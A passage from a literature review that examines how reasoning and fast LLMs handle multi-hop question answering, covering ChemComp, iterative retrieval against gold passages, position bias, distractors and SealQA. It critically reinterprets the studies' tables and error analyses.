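Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built the chemistry set, ChemComp. They took introductions from papers on ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server, and used GPT-4o to extract facts that link one chemical entity to another. Software then picked chains of one to four linked facts, each from a different source text, and OpenAI's o3-mini turned each chain into a question with a short answer. One chain runs from carbon dioxide to formic acid to carbonylation reactions. Its question is, in effect, which process safely forms carboxylic acids by using the simplest carboxylic acid, which is made from carbon dioxide, as a non-gaseous substitute.

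Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, put 1,186 of these questions to eleven models (counting Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice, with thinking off and on) under three conditions:

- **No passages:** The model answers from stored knowledge.
- **Gold passages:** The model receives one passage per hop, about 188 tokens each, all at once.
- **Iterative retrieval:** The model searches for itself, in up to five rounds.

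GPT-5-mini graded the answers, with instructions to accept synonyms and chemical formulas. The table gives the percentage correct, with group means calculated from the individual scores. The last column gives the average number of tokens each model wrote when given the gold passages.

| Model | No passages | Gold passages | Iterative retrieval | Tokens (gold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 56.3 | 82.0 | 10 |
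| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 37.5 | 68.1 | 84.5 | 30 |
| Mistral Large | 32.3 | 72.6 | 75.3 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.1 | 53.5 | 70.4 | 11 |
| **Mean of 4 fast models** | **31.8** | **62.6** | **78.0** | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 39.8 | 73.3 | 86.1 | 715 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 552 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.0 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 573 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 73.9 | 84.4 | 1,184 |
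| GPT-5 | 45.1 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 713 |
| GLM 4.6 | 35.5 | 72.5 | 78.7 | 752 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 | 780 |
| **Mean of 7 reasoning models** | **40.2** | **72.8** | **82.5** | |
| **Gap between the means** | **8.4** | **10.2** | **4.5** | |

The reasoning models lead in every condition, and their lead is largest with perfect evidence. But the group means give only a rough comparison. All eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, and the reasoning models are mostly newer, so they may be better models regardless of reasoning. With only four fast models, a single one can also change the gap a lot. Mistral Large, a fast model, scored 72.6% on gold passages after writing 14 tokens, about the same score as the reasoning models. Without it, the gap would be 13.5 points.

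### How much of the gap comes from writing no working?

With gold passages, the fast models answered in 10 to 30 tokens, only enough to name a compound, while the reasoning models wrote hundreds of tokens before answering. Part of the fast models' deficit may therefore come from having no room to work through the question, regardless of how they were trained.

Astaraki and colleagues tested this with three of the models. They supplied the same gold passages but told the model to split the question into sub-questions, search the passages for each answer, and check the extracted quotes before giving a final answer. With this prompt, GPT-4o rose from 56.3% to 78.1%, using 262 tokens on average. No reasoning model scored that high with the plain prompt. This comparison favors GPT-4o, however, because only one reasoning setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on, was given the new prompt, and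 it reached 83.2%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives the cleanest comparison, since both settings use the same model:

| Condition | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 37.52 | 39.80 | 2.3 |
| Gold passages, plain prompt | 68.13 | 73.27 | 5.1 |
| Gold passages, step-by-step prompt | 81.45 | 83.22 | 1.8 |
| Iterative retrieval | 84.49 | 86.09 | 1.6 |

With the plain prompt, turning thinking on yields about 61 more correct answers. When both modes write out their steps, the gain is about 21. If the two runs were independent samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3 points. Running both modes on the same questions should reduce that noise somewhat, but the paper includes no paired test. The 5.1-point gain is probably real, but the other gains could be zero.

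For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an instruction to write out the steps provides most of the benefit of thinking when the evidence is perfect. The instruction helped by 13.3 points, compared with 5.1 for thinking. This effect is surprisingly large, given that Sprague and colleagues found only small benefits from step-by-step prompting outside maths and logic. It may be larger here because the fast models wrote almost no working in the baseline.

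Writing more can't fully explain the gain, though, because Claude with thinking on already wrote 715 tokens under the plain prompt, and the new prompt still added 10 points. The new prompt's instruction never to use outside knowledge may also have helped. Khodadad and colleagues looked at 50 ChemComp questions that many models had missed. In 61% of cases, the models had used the supplied text but picked the wrong item from it. In the other 39%, they gave answers that weren't in the text, apparently from memory. A model can still make that second mistake after hundreds of tokens of reasoning. Astaraki and colleagues would have had to test the instructions one at a time to know which one caused the gain.

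### Can searching beat perfect evidence?

Astaraki and colleagues found, most surprisingly, that all eleven models did better when they had to find the evidence themselves than when they were given exactly the right passages.

The system first searches with the original question and gives the model the ten best-matching chunks of text. The model then either answers or writes a short partial answer and a new query for the next missing fact. In each later round it sees ten new chunks, its earlier queries and partial answers, and up to two chunks from each earlier round. After five rounds it has to answer.

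This procedure makes every model write out its steps. GPT-4o wrote 10 tokens when given the gold passages and 449 when searching. Writing out the steps probably explains why the gap between fast and reasoning models shrinks to 4.5 points in this condition, and it also accounts for most of the headline result. GPT-4o gained 25.6 points by searching, the most of any model, but 21.8 of those points came from the step-by-step prompt alone, without searching. For Claude, the prompt alone accounted for 13.3 of the 16.4 points gained with thinking off and 10.0 of the 12.8 gained with thinking on.

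Searching still scores 3 to 4 points higher. Astaraki and colleagues argue that receiving evidence in stages keeps the model focused on one hop at a time. They rule out extra computation as the reason, because Claude with thinking off wrote more tokens with the step-by-step prompt (910) than when searching (715) and still scored lower. They also checked whether long gold contexts were overloading the models. The questions that only searching solved had gold passages about as long as those for the other questions, which counts against that explanation.

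But there are more mundane explanations for a difference this small. "Perfect evidence" here means the passages the question writer used, which aren't necessarily the most helpful ones. A searching model sees far more text, so it may find the same fact stated more clearly, or context that clarifies an ambiguous question. The grading may also favour searching models. They could add a brief explanation to their answers, and the grader accepted long answers that clearly named the right entity.

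Searching helped on some questions and hurt on others. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching, but it missed about 11% that it could answer from the gold passages, for a net gain of 2.7 points. GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored 80.9% when searching, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4o, although it had led by 15 points with gold passages. It often stopped searching after one round, including on three- and four-hop questions.

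### What still goes wrong

Astaraki and colleagues classified the failures in the search condition, counting only questions that each model got wrong without passages. They had a language model read the search logs alongside the known chain of facts and label each failure. They describe four main problems.

- **Missing a hop.** The search never finds a passage about one of the facts. Accuracy was 49.2% when this happened and 77.9% when it didn't. Astaraki and colleagues write that the last hop is the one most at risk, but they give no breakdown by hop.
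- **Failing to use evidence already found.** The right answer is in the retrieved text, but the model names something else, answers vaguely or merges two entities. This label applied to 87.3% of wrong answers. Counting only cases where the search had found every hop, the figure was still 58.6%.
- **Fixating on a similar but wrong term.** One question asked which class of ligands works *alongside* a second class, which it described without naming. The first search found a sentence that named both. The model then kept searching for the class in the description, phosphines, and gave that as its answer. Accuracy was 30.9% in runs with this problem and 84.8% in the rest.
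- **Stopping too early.** The model answers before it has enough evidence. These runs were right 61.5% of the time, against 74.2% for runs that stopped at a sensible point. Searching for too long did little harm (73.2%).

These accuracy differences overstate the damage, because hard questions cause more of these problems and are also harder to answer anyway. The labels are also imprecise. Astaraki and colleagues call the second problem "composition failure", but picking the wrong entity from a passage is a failure to extract evidence, not to combine it. Some of the answers marked wrong may be nearly right. In their example, the reference answer was "uranium chemistry" and the model answered "actinide chemistry". Uranium is an actinide, but the grader was instructed to reject answers that name a broader class than the reference does.

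Even so, the results suggest that using evidence is a bigger problem than finding it. Models missed a hop on about 16.5% of these questions. Putting this into the formula from the start of the section gives

0.835 × 77.9% + 0.165 × 49.2% = 73.2%

If the search had found every passage and nothing else had changed, accuracy would have risen by less than 5 points, to about 77.9%, leaving about 22 points of error.

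Averaging the paper's figures by group gives a hint about where reasoning helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is shown separately:

| Share of questions affected | 4 fast models | 7 reasoning models | Claude, thinking off | Claude, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed at least one hop | 16.6% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| Fixated on a wrong term | 23.1% | 17.9% | 20.4% | 19.1% |

Reasoning models missed evidence as often as fast ones, but they were less likely to fixate on a lookalike. This would fit the idea that reasoning helps a model tell relevant text from irrelevant text, which experiments with added distractors test more directly. In the Claude pair, however, the difference nearly disappears, so the group result may be due to the reasoning models being newer rather than to reasoning itself. The figures for stopping early are too inconsistent to compare, because one table gives GPT-4o the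 highest rate, at 35.0%, while the text describes it as tending to search for too long.

### More hops, and easier questions

Khodadad and colleagues tested 13 models on ChemComp with and without gold passages, again counting the Claude modes separately in their results, which makes 14 sets of scores. This isn't independent confirmation of Astaraki and colleagues' results. The two teams overlap, and for the seven models and modes that appear in both papers the scores are identical. It does add more models, and scores by number of hops. With gold passages, the means for the seven fast and seven reasoning entries are:

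| Hops | Fast (%) | Reasoning (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 76 | 5 |
| 2 | 59 | 69 | 10 |
| 3 | 58 | 70 | 12 |
| 4 | 56 | 65 | 9 |

The gap between reasoning and fast models roughly doubles once a question needs more than one passage. Reasoning may help with planning and combining passages, which matter only on those questions. But the fast models again had to answer without writing out any working, which should hurt more when there are several steps to keep track of. Scores for fast models that do write out their steps, reported separately for each number of hops, would distinguish these explanations.

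Accuracy falls surprisingly little from one hop to four. At 76% per hop, Trivedi and colleagues' formula gives about 33% for four hops (0.76⁴), but the reasoning models reach 65%. One likely reason is that they skip hops. In the carbonylation example, the passage that contains the answer also mentions non-gaseous substitutes and the manufacture of carboxylic acids. A model can match those words without working out which substance comes from carbon dioxide. Perfect evidence makes this easier because it contains no distractors.

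Faulty questions may also contribute, since they lower the one-hop scores without making the later hops harder. Chemists reviewed 120 of the questions and rated 12 poor, mostly because more than one answer was valid. A model is marked wrong if it gives a valid answer other than the reference, so some of the errors with perfect evidence aren't reasoning errors.

Khodadad and colleagues also ran the models on chemistry-related questions from HotpotQA, supplying only the supporting articles. Here the reasoning models averaged 87.5% and the fast models 82.4%. That leaves out Mistral Large, which scored 1.1% with the articles, presumably because the software couldn't read its output. (Khodadad and colleagues include that score in their overall average of 79%. Without it, the average is 85%.)

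The Claude pair shows something more interesting:

| Gain from turning thinking on (points) | No passages | Gold passages |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA chemistry questions | 6.8 | 1.2 |
| ChemComp | 2.3 | 5.1 |

On questions drawn from Wikipedia, thinking helped Claude mainly when it answered without the articles, and added almost nothing with them. On ChemComp, however, most of the benefit appeared when the evidence was provided. Chen and colleagues' Qwen3 results showed a similar split between HotpotQA and the harder MuSiQue. A study that uses only HotpotQA could therefore miss the benefit of thinking when a model is given evidence.

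### Does perfect evidence rule out memory?

Supplying the gold passages removes retrieval errors, but models can still answer from stored knowledge. On ChemComp, the reasoning models answered 40.2% of questions correctly without any text, against 31.8% for the fast models. A rough correction is to take the questions each group missed without text and calculate the share it got right with the passages. For the reasoning models this is (72.8 − 40.2) / (100 − 40.2), or about 55%. For the fast models it is about 45%. This assumes that the passages never turn a right answer into a wrong one, which isn't quite true, but the reasoning models still lead by around 9 points. Better stored knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap.

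However, ChemComp only partly separates the two. Its source papers go back to 2017, and introductions tend to repeat well-known facts, so models may have seen many of those facts in training. Khodadad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully prevent this.

The obvious remedy is to use newer documents. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, describe HybridRAG-Bench, which builds questions from scientific papers that appeared after the tested models' training data ends. The evidence combines ordinary text with a graph of facts extracted from it. To show why dates matter, they gave three Qwen models questions written in March 2024 about films, without any passages. Qwen2-72B, with training data up to June 2023, got 24.4% right, while the smaller but newer Qwen3-32B got 43.9%. When the reasoning models in a comparison are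 also the newer ones, as they mostly are in Astaraki and colleagues' study, any advantage they show may therefore come partly from having learned more of the answers in training.

Even on the new papers, models answered about 23% to 44% of questions correctly without retrieval, but the rate depended on the type of question. Qwen2.5-72B, answering directly, got 56% to 69% of the "counterfactual" questions right. These ask what would change if some fact were different, so a model can often answer them with general good sense rather than remembered knowledge. On ordinary multi-hop questions it got only 7% to 16% right, and retrieval raised this to between 35% and 42%.

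HybridRAG-Bench separates retrieval from memory reasonably well, at least on its multi-hop questions, but it doesn't separate reasoning from memory. Lin and colleagues didn't test the models with gold passages, so a wrong answer could come from poor retrieval or poor reasoning. They also didn't compare reasoning models with matched fast models.

Changing the facts works better than relying on dates. Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, took MuSiQue questions and rewrote the gold passages so that each step led to an invented name. The question stays the same, but the remembered answer is now wrong. These are the exact-match scores for two of their models, the small fast model Qwen2.5-7B and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro:

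| Evidence | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold passages | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Rewritten gold passages | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| No passages, invented answer required | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Neither model can score from memory on the rewritten version, yet Gemini's lead grows slightly, from 24 to 26 points, so its advantage on MuSiQue must come mostly from using the text. That advantage may not be due to reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a much stronger model in general than the 7-billion-parameter model. The 8-point drop in Gemini's score is also hard to interpret. The questions still refer to real people and places, so the rewritten passages contradict facts Gemini learned in training, and it may sometimes answer from memory instead of the text.

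Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, avoid that conflict by renaming everything. They generated two matching sets of documents with the same facts and the same links between them. One uses real names, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Toronto, and the other uses invented ones, Caleb Ardent and Metrovale. Each multi-hop question exists in both versions, so the reasoning is identical and only the value of stored knowledge differs. They measure that value as

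knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Retrieval narrowed this difference but didn't eliminate it, so models still benefited from familiar names even when they had documents to read. High scores on real-world questions therefore overstate how well a model would do on a company's private files, even with a perfect retriever. To isolate the effect of thinking on reading, one could run the same model on the invented-name version with thinking off and on, using gold passages and the same step-by-step prompt both times.

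## Experiments that move passages and add irrelevant ones

A real retriever usually returns the gold passages mixed with distractors, ordered by similarity score. That order can affect the answer, because a model may overlook a passage depending on its position in the prompt. This is called position bias, and its best-known form is "lost in the middle". *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a drop of more than 20 points for the older model GPT-3.5 when the passage with the answer was in the middle of the prompt. Multi-step questions carry more risk because the model needs several passages, and any of them may be in a position where the model overlooks it.

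Researchers measure position bias by changing only the order of the passages. The question, the content of the passages and the model's stored knowledge stay the same, so a consistent change in accuracy must come from how the model uses the text.

### Missed evidence or failed combination?

Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, gave models 18 passages per question, 2 gold and 16 distractors. They divided the prompt into three blocks of six passages (beginning, middle and end) and placed the two gold passages either in the same block or in different blocks. They used 1,246 two-hop questions from MuSiQue, scored by exact match, and 402 multiple-choice questions from NeoQA, a dataset about invented news events.

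In the Halvern Library example, passage A might come first and passage B eleventh. If the model answers wrongly, it may have overlooked B, or it may have read both passages and failed to connect them. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues added a pointer to the prompt, such as a sentence saying that the answer is in Document 1 and Document 11. If the pointer raises accuracy, the model had been missing evidence. If accuracy stays low, the model has trouble reading the passages or combining them. Misleading pointers, which name distractors, test whether a model checks what it is told.

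These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B, a fast model, on 600 of the MuSiQue questions, with one gold passage in the beginning block and one in the middle:

| Pointer | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Both passages right | 46.7 |
| One right, one wrong | 35.8 |
| Both wrong | 14.0 |

Correct pointers added 16 points, so the model could often use passages it had been missing. The smaller models also gained 4.8 to 11.5 points when both gold passages were in the end block.

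Zhang and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from not recognizing the evidence. This reasonably explains the accuracy lost when passages are badly placed, but not all the errors. When they supplied only the two gold passages, leaving no irrelevant text to hide the evidence, none of the smaller models got more than 44.7% of the MuSiQue questions right. Strict scoring explains part of this. They estimate that a more lenient score would add roughly 8 to 15 points, which would still leave many errors.

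Besides showing the model where to look, the pointers may discourage it from declaring a question unanswerable. The MuSiQue prompt allowed that response, but the pointers state that the answer is in two named passages.

The kind of distractor also matters. On NeoQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.9% with only the gold passages. It scored between 58.5% and 62.3% with distractors from unrelated stories, depending on position, and between 51.0% and 53.2% with distractors from the same story. Passages about the same people and events lowered the score about twice as much as unrelated ones.

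### Does the worst-placed passage set the limit?

Moving the two gold passages further apart within one block typically changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Moving both to another block could change accuracy far more. Ministral-8B lost 14.7 points on MuSiQue when both passages moved from the beginning to the end. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell towards the level of the worse block when the gold passages were in different blocks. They first called this the "Weakest Link Law" and, in a later version of the paper, the "Weakest Link Effect".

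Some drop is to be expected, because a two-hop question needs both facts. Suppose a model notices a passage in the beginning block with probability b and one in the middle block with probability m, independently, and answers correctly with probability c once it has noticed both. Its accuracy is then

- both passages at the beginning: c × b²
- both in the middle: c × m²
- one in each: c × b × m

The last value is the geometric mean of the other two, which is slightly below their average. A strict weakest-link law predicts a lower score, equal to that of the worse block. The paper's results allow a comparison (2Wiki is short for the compositional questions of 2WikiMultihopQA, and Qwen3-8B has thinking off):

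| Model and dataset | Both at beginning | Both in middle | One in each, predicted if independent | One in each, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2Wiki | 34.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 | 28.5 |
| Ministral-8B, 2Wiki | 39.7 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2Wiki | 39.8 | 31.0 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | 38.2 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 30.5 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, the observed scores are closer to the independent prediction than to the worse block's score. On MuSiQue, however, the 32B model scores slightly below the worse block. Qwen3-8B's score on three-hop MuSiQue questions is also close to the worse block's. It scored 24.2% with two gold passages at the beginning and one in the middle, compared with 29.9% with all three at the beginning and 23.3% with all three in the middle.

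The comparison is uneven, though. In the two-hop runs with both gold passages in one block, one of them always came first in that block, so the "beginning" score always benefits from a gold passage at the top of the prompt. In the split runs, a gold passage was there only some of the time, and position within the block made a large difference. Qwen3-8B scored 37.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA when the two passages came first in their blocks and 30.6% when they came last. So "law" is too strong a word, and much of the beginning block's advantage may come from its first few passages. A single badly placed passage still lowers accuracy, even when the other is in the best position.

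### Thinking on and off in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B was the only model that Zhang and colleagues ran in both modes:

| Measure | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, gold passages only (%) | 42.5 | 44.7 |
| NeoQA, gold passages only (%) | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Gain from correct pointers on MuSiQue, gold at beginning (points) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Same, gold in middle | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| Same, gold at end | 8.3 | 4.8 |
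| Tokens written per NeoQA question | 243 | 1,485 |

With perfect evidence, thinking added 2.2 points on MuSiQue and nothing on NeoQA. Any large benefit from thinking on these questions must therefore come from helping the model find the right passages among the distractors.

The pointer results suggest that thinking partly keeps the model from overlooking passages. In the middle and end blocks, correct pointers added about 5 points with thinking on and more than 8 with it off. They would have added nothing with thinking on if the model had stopped overlooking passages entirely. Thinking removed roughly two fifths of the missed evidence in those blocks. The pattern doesn't hold on NeoQA, where correct pointers helped the thinking mode by 1.0 to 2.9 points and the direct mode by 0.8 to 1.8.

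Zhang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that thinking overrides position bias and lets the model answer as accurately with distractors as with the gold passages alone. They suggest that distractors may even help by prompting more careful checking. But they report in their appendix that every model, including Qwen3-8B with thinking on, did worse on MuSiQue when distractors were added. The gains from pointers also fit better with distractors lowering accuracy.

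Zhang and colleagues report that the thinking mode's accuracy stayed high and varied little when pointers were misleading, while fast models tended to follow the wrong directions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which they ran only with thinking off, misleading pointers lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the compositional questions by about 5 points. Larger fast models also lost accuracy, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully. Qwen2.5-14B lost up to 13.6 points on the same questions, and Qwen2.5-32B lost up to 19.2 on MuSiQue. On NeoQA, misleading pointers did little harm even to fast models, so the evidence that thinking protects against them comes mainly from one 8B model on MuSiQue.

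### Large models show little position bias in English

The models in that study were small. Li and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave each model 20 passages, of which only one held the answer, and moved that passage between the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last positions. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap in exact match, in points, between a model's best and worst positions with thinking off:

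| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

Without thinking, the large models have gaps of only 2 to 3 points in English. Even these figures probably overstate the position bias, because five scores would differ somewhat by chance alone. Thinking therefore has little bias to remove in English. It has more to remove in Arabic, where both DeepSeek models have gaps of about 6 points.

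DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 scored more evenly across passage positions with thinking on, and Li and colleagues describe thinking models as "nearly immune to position bias". However, the questions were single-hop, and the other 19 passages were sampled at random from the same dataset. The models didn't have to plan or combine facts and had few similar-looking passages to reject, so the result may not carry over to questions like those in MuSiQue.

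Li and colleagues also looked at why thinking helped. They compared DeepSeek-V3.2 in its two modes, giving a question one point for each of the five positions at which the model answered correctly. Thinking scored higher on 65 questions, which they sorted by what had gone wrong with thinking off:

- **Conflicting documents (38.4%):** The model failed to compare or reconcile passages that disagreed.
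- **Picking out the relevant document (27.7%):** The model cited supporting passages but left out the most relevant one.
- **Unexplained (33.9%):** Neither the model's answer nor the reference showed why thinking did better.

About two thirds of these gains came from weighing passages against each other, which is mostly part of extracting evidence. But Li and colleagues sorted only the questions on which thinking did better, not those on which it did worse, so the percentages show where thinking can help but don't measure its net benefit. A question also needed only one extra correct answer out of five to enter the group, so some of the 65 may be there by chance.

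Ordinary step-by-step prompting may reduce position bias too. Li and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions, where the bias means favoring an option because of its letter. With thinking off, adding "Let's think step by step" cut the gap between letters from 12.1 points to 2.7 for Qwen3-235B. But DeepSeek-V3.2's gap, which was already small, grew from 1.6 points to 3.4.

### How written reasoning collects items one by one

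Written steps might help because they let a model look up one item at a time and store each result in its own text. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, examined this with a counting task. They scattered between 1 and 20 short records, each giving a city's score in an audit, through essays totaling 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and asked how many records there were. They compared thinking and direct answers in twelve pairs, most of them one model with a switch. Thinking raised average accuracy by between 28 and 63 points. Some of the averages, in percent:

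| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.3 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.5 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron Nano v2 9B | 17.9 | 60.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B (two separate models) | 50.1 | 78.1 |

Shan and colleagues examined the attention heads in Qwen3-8B and the small model Gemma-4-E4B. These components determine how much weight each earlier piece of text gets when the model writes the next token. With thinking off, the relevant heads spread their attention over all the records at once just before the model answered. This blurred the internal signal, and neighboring counts became hard to distinguish as the number grew. With thinking on, the model listed the records one by one, and just before it wrote each item, certain heads concentrated on the next record in the passage.

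Two interventions show that the models depend on this process:

- **Switching off the heads:** Disabling the heads that look up the next record raised the rate at which the model got the next item wrong by 60 points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads raised it by 10 and 7 points.
- **Erasing the text:** Once the list was complete, the researchers blanked out the model's internal representation of the original records. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they blanked out the written list instead, it fell to 1% and 15%.

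So by the time the model answers, it is reading from its own notes and no longer needs the passage. Shan and colleagues found key parts of the same process when they turned thinking off and told the model to list the records. Their result fits the large gain Astaraki and colleagues got from a step-by-step prompt, and suggests that a fast model can use the same method if it has room to write notes before answering.

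The same method could help with a chain of facts. On the Halvern question, writing down "Ines Tollan" would record the first fact and give the model the name to search for next. Shan and colleagues didn't test such chains. In their main task, every record fits one description, so the model needs no plan, and the surrounding essays contain no near-matches to reject.

The gain from thinking also depends on the number of records. In passages of 1,000 tokens, median accuracy with thinking off was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Most multi-hop questions need only two to four facts, so a fast model may be accurate enough when the prompt is short. In longer prompts, thinking helps even with few records. With 5 records in 20,000 tokens, Gemma-4-26B-A4B got 43.3% right with thinking off and 93.3% with it on.

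When a model looks items up one at a time, errors build up over the lookups, as they do over hops in Trivedi and colleagues' formula. If each lookup fails 2% of the time, the chance of getting every item right is 96% for two items but only 67% for twenty, and the failure rate per lookup seems to rise as the text gets longer. On very long prompts, thinking can even lower accuracy. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 of 30 runs with thinking off and 14 of 30 with it on. In 12 of the thinking runs, it used up its 4,096-token limit, often repeating itself.

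### When search results mislead

In the experiments above, the right passage was always in the prompt, but a web search may return only pages that are outdated, contradictory or irrelevant. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Seal-Hard, a set of 254 questions designed to produce such results. Almost three quarters of them involve multi-hop reasoning, calculation, or reading tables and charts. One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results point to the 2018 Turing Award, but the answer is the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

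Pham and colleagues put Google results into the prompts of several models. These are the percentages correct on Seal-Hard:

| Model | Type | No search | With search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fast | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fast | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The search results halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy. It fell most on questions whose answers dated from before 2024, from 35.6% to 14.8%, but rose from 0% to 5.4% on questions about 2025. R1 could answer many of the older questions correctly without the search results, which led it to wrong answers. Qwen3-235B could answer far fewer, so its accuracy had less room to fall, and the two models ended up with almost the same score. Pham and colleagues infer that advanced reasoning models can be highly vulnerable to noise. R1's reasoning failed to protect it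 from bad evidence, but the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made it more vulnerable.

The second model that Pham and colleagues call vulnerable is o3-mini, but their figures for it conflict. In one table, search lowers its accuracy from 14.6% to 12.2%, and in another, search raises it from 12.6% to 14.2%. With either figure, o3-mini loses the lead it had over GPT-4.1 when the researchers supplied only the gold documents. In that test, o3-mini answered 56.7% of questions correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 48.0%. With Google results in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 14.6%, higher than both figures for o3-mini. One reason may be that the search results for many of these questions don't contain the correct answer, so reading them more carefully doesn't help.

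A variant called LongSeal tests how much distractors matter when the answer is present, by placing one useful document among 12, 20 or 30 that seem relevant but don't help. With the useful document first, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 24.0% with 12 distractors to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The useful document's position made little difference, as Li and colleagues found for larger models in English. Pham and colleagues ran only fast models on LongSeal, so the results don't show whether reasoning would have prevented the decline.

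They did test whether more reasoning helps, using Seal-0, the 111 hardest questions. OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| o3 | 11.7% | 17.1% | 14.4% |

Extra reasoning effort brought no reliable gain in the tests by Pham and colleagues, who suggest that longer reasoning over noisy results can amplify irrelevant information. The scores are too close together to show this effect. On 111 questions, o4-mini answered two fewer correctly at high effort than at low, and o3 answered three fewer at high than at medium. The models' answers also vary between runs. At medium effort, o4-mini got 5.4% right in one attempt, but 16.2% when a correct answer in any of five attempts counted. Because o3 and o4-mini ran their own searches,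 effort may also have changed what they found.

Seal-0 isn't a fair test of reasoning models against fast ones. Pham and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout had all failed in repeated attempts, so those fast models score zero by design.

Later reasoning models do much better on Seal-0. GPT-5 with search reached 43.2%, and LLM Stats' *Seal-0* leaderboard lists Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 57.4%. Some of that progress may come from access to the answers rather than better handling of noise. The questions and answers have been public since 2025, and Pham and colleagues warn that they can't stop a model with web access from finding them.

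## What the reasoning traces show about errors

In the experiments so far, researchers changed the evidence and inferred the cause of errors from the scores. They can also compare the reasoning trace, the steps a reasoning model writes before its answer, with the steps the question requires. On the Halvern question, a trace that never mentions Ines Tollan suggests bad planning, while a trace in which the model finds her but concludes "Port Arden" suggests a misreading. The trace can reveal the cause of an error only if the answer depended on what the model wrote, which researchers need separate experiments to establish.

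### Counting hops

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by hand in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*. They gave 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue to six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They kept 1,080 of the 1,440 outputs after dropping questions whose passages lacked the answer.

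They count a hop each time the model takes evidence from a new document, and compare the total with the number the question requires:

| Hops taken | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| As many as required | Fully correct | Every hop is right |
| As many as required | Partially correct | At least one hop uses a wrong document, entity or relation |
| Too few | Fully correct | The hops taken are right, but others are missing |
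| Too few | Partially correct | Hops are missing, and some of those taken are wrong |
| Too many | Trailing irrelevance | All the required hops come first, then irrelevant ones |
| Too many | Early irrelevance | Irrelevant hops come before or among the required ones |
| Any number | Misinterpretation | The model misunderstands the question from the start |

Here is how three of these would look on the Halvern question:

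- **Too few, fully correct:** The model reads passage A and answers "Ines Tollan".
- **Trailing irrelevance:** It finds Tollan in A and Skelby in B, then reads about the town hall in C before answering "Skelby".
- **Early irrelevance:** It starts with C and considers Paul Destry, then turns to A and B. It may still end up with Dunmarsh.

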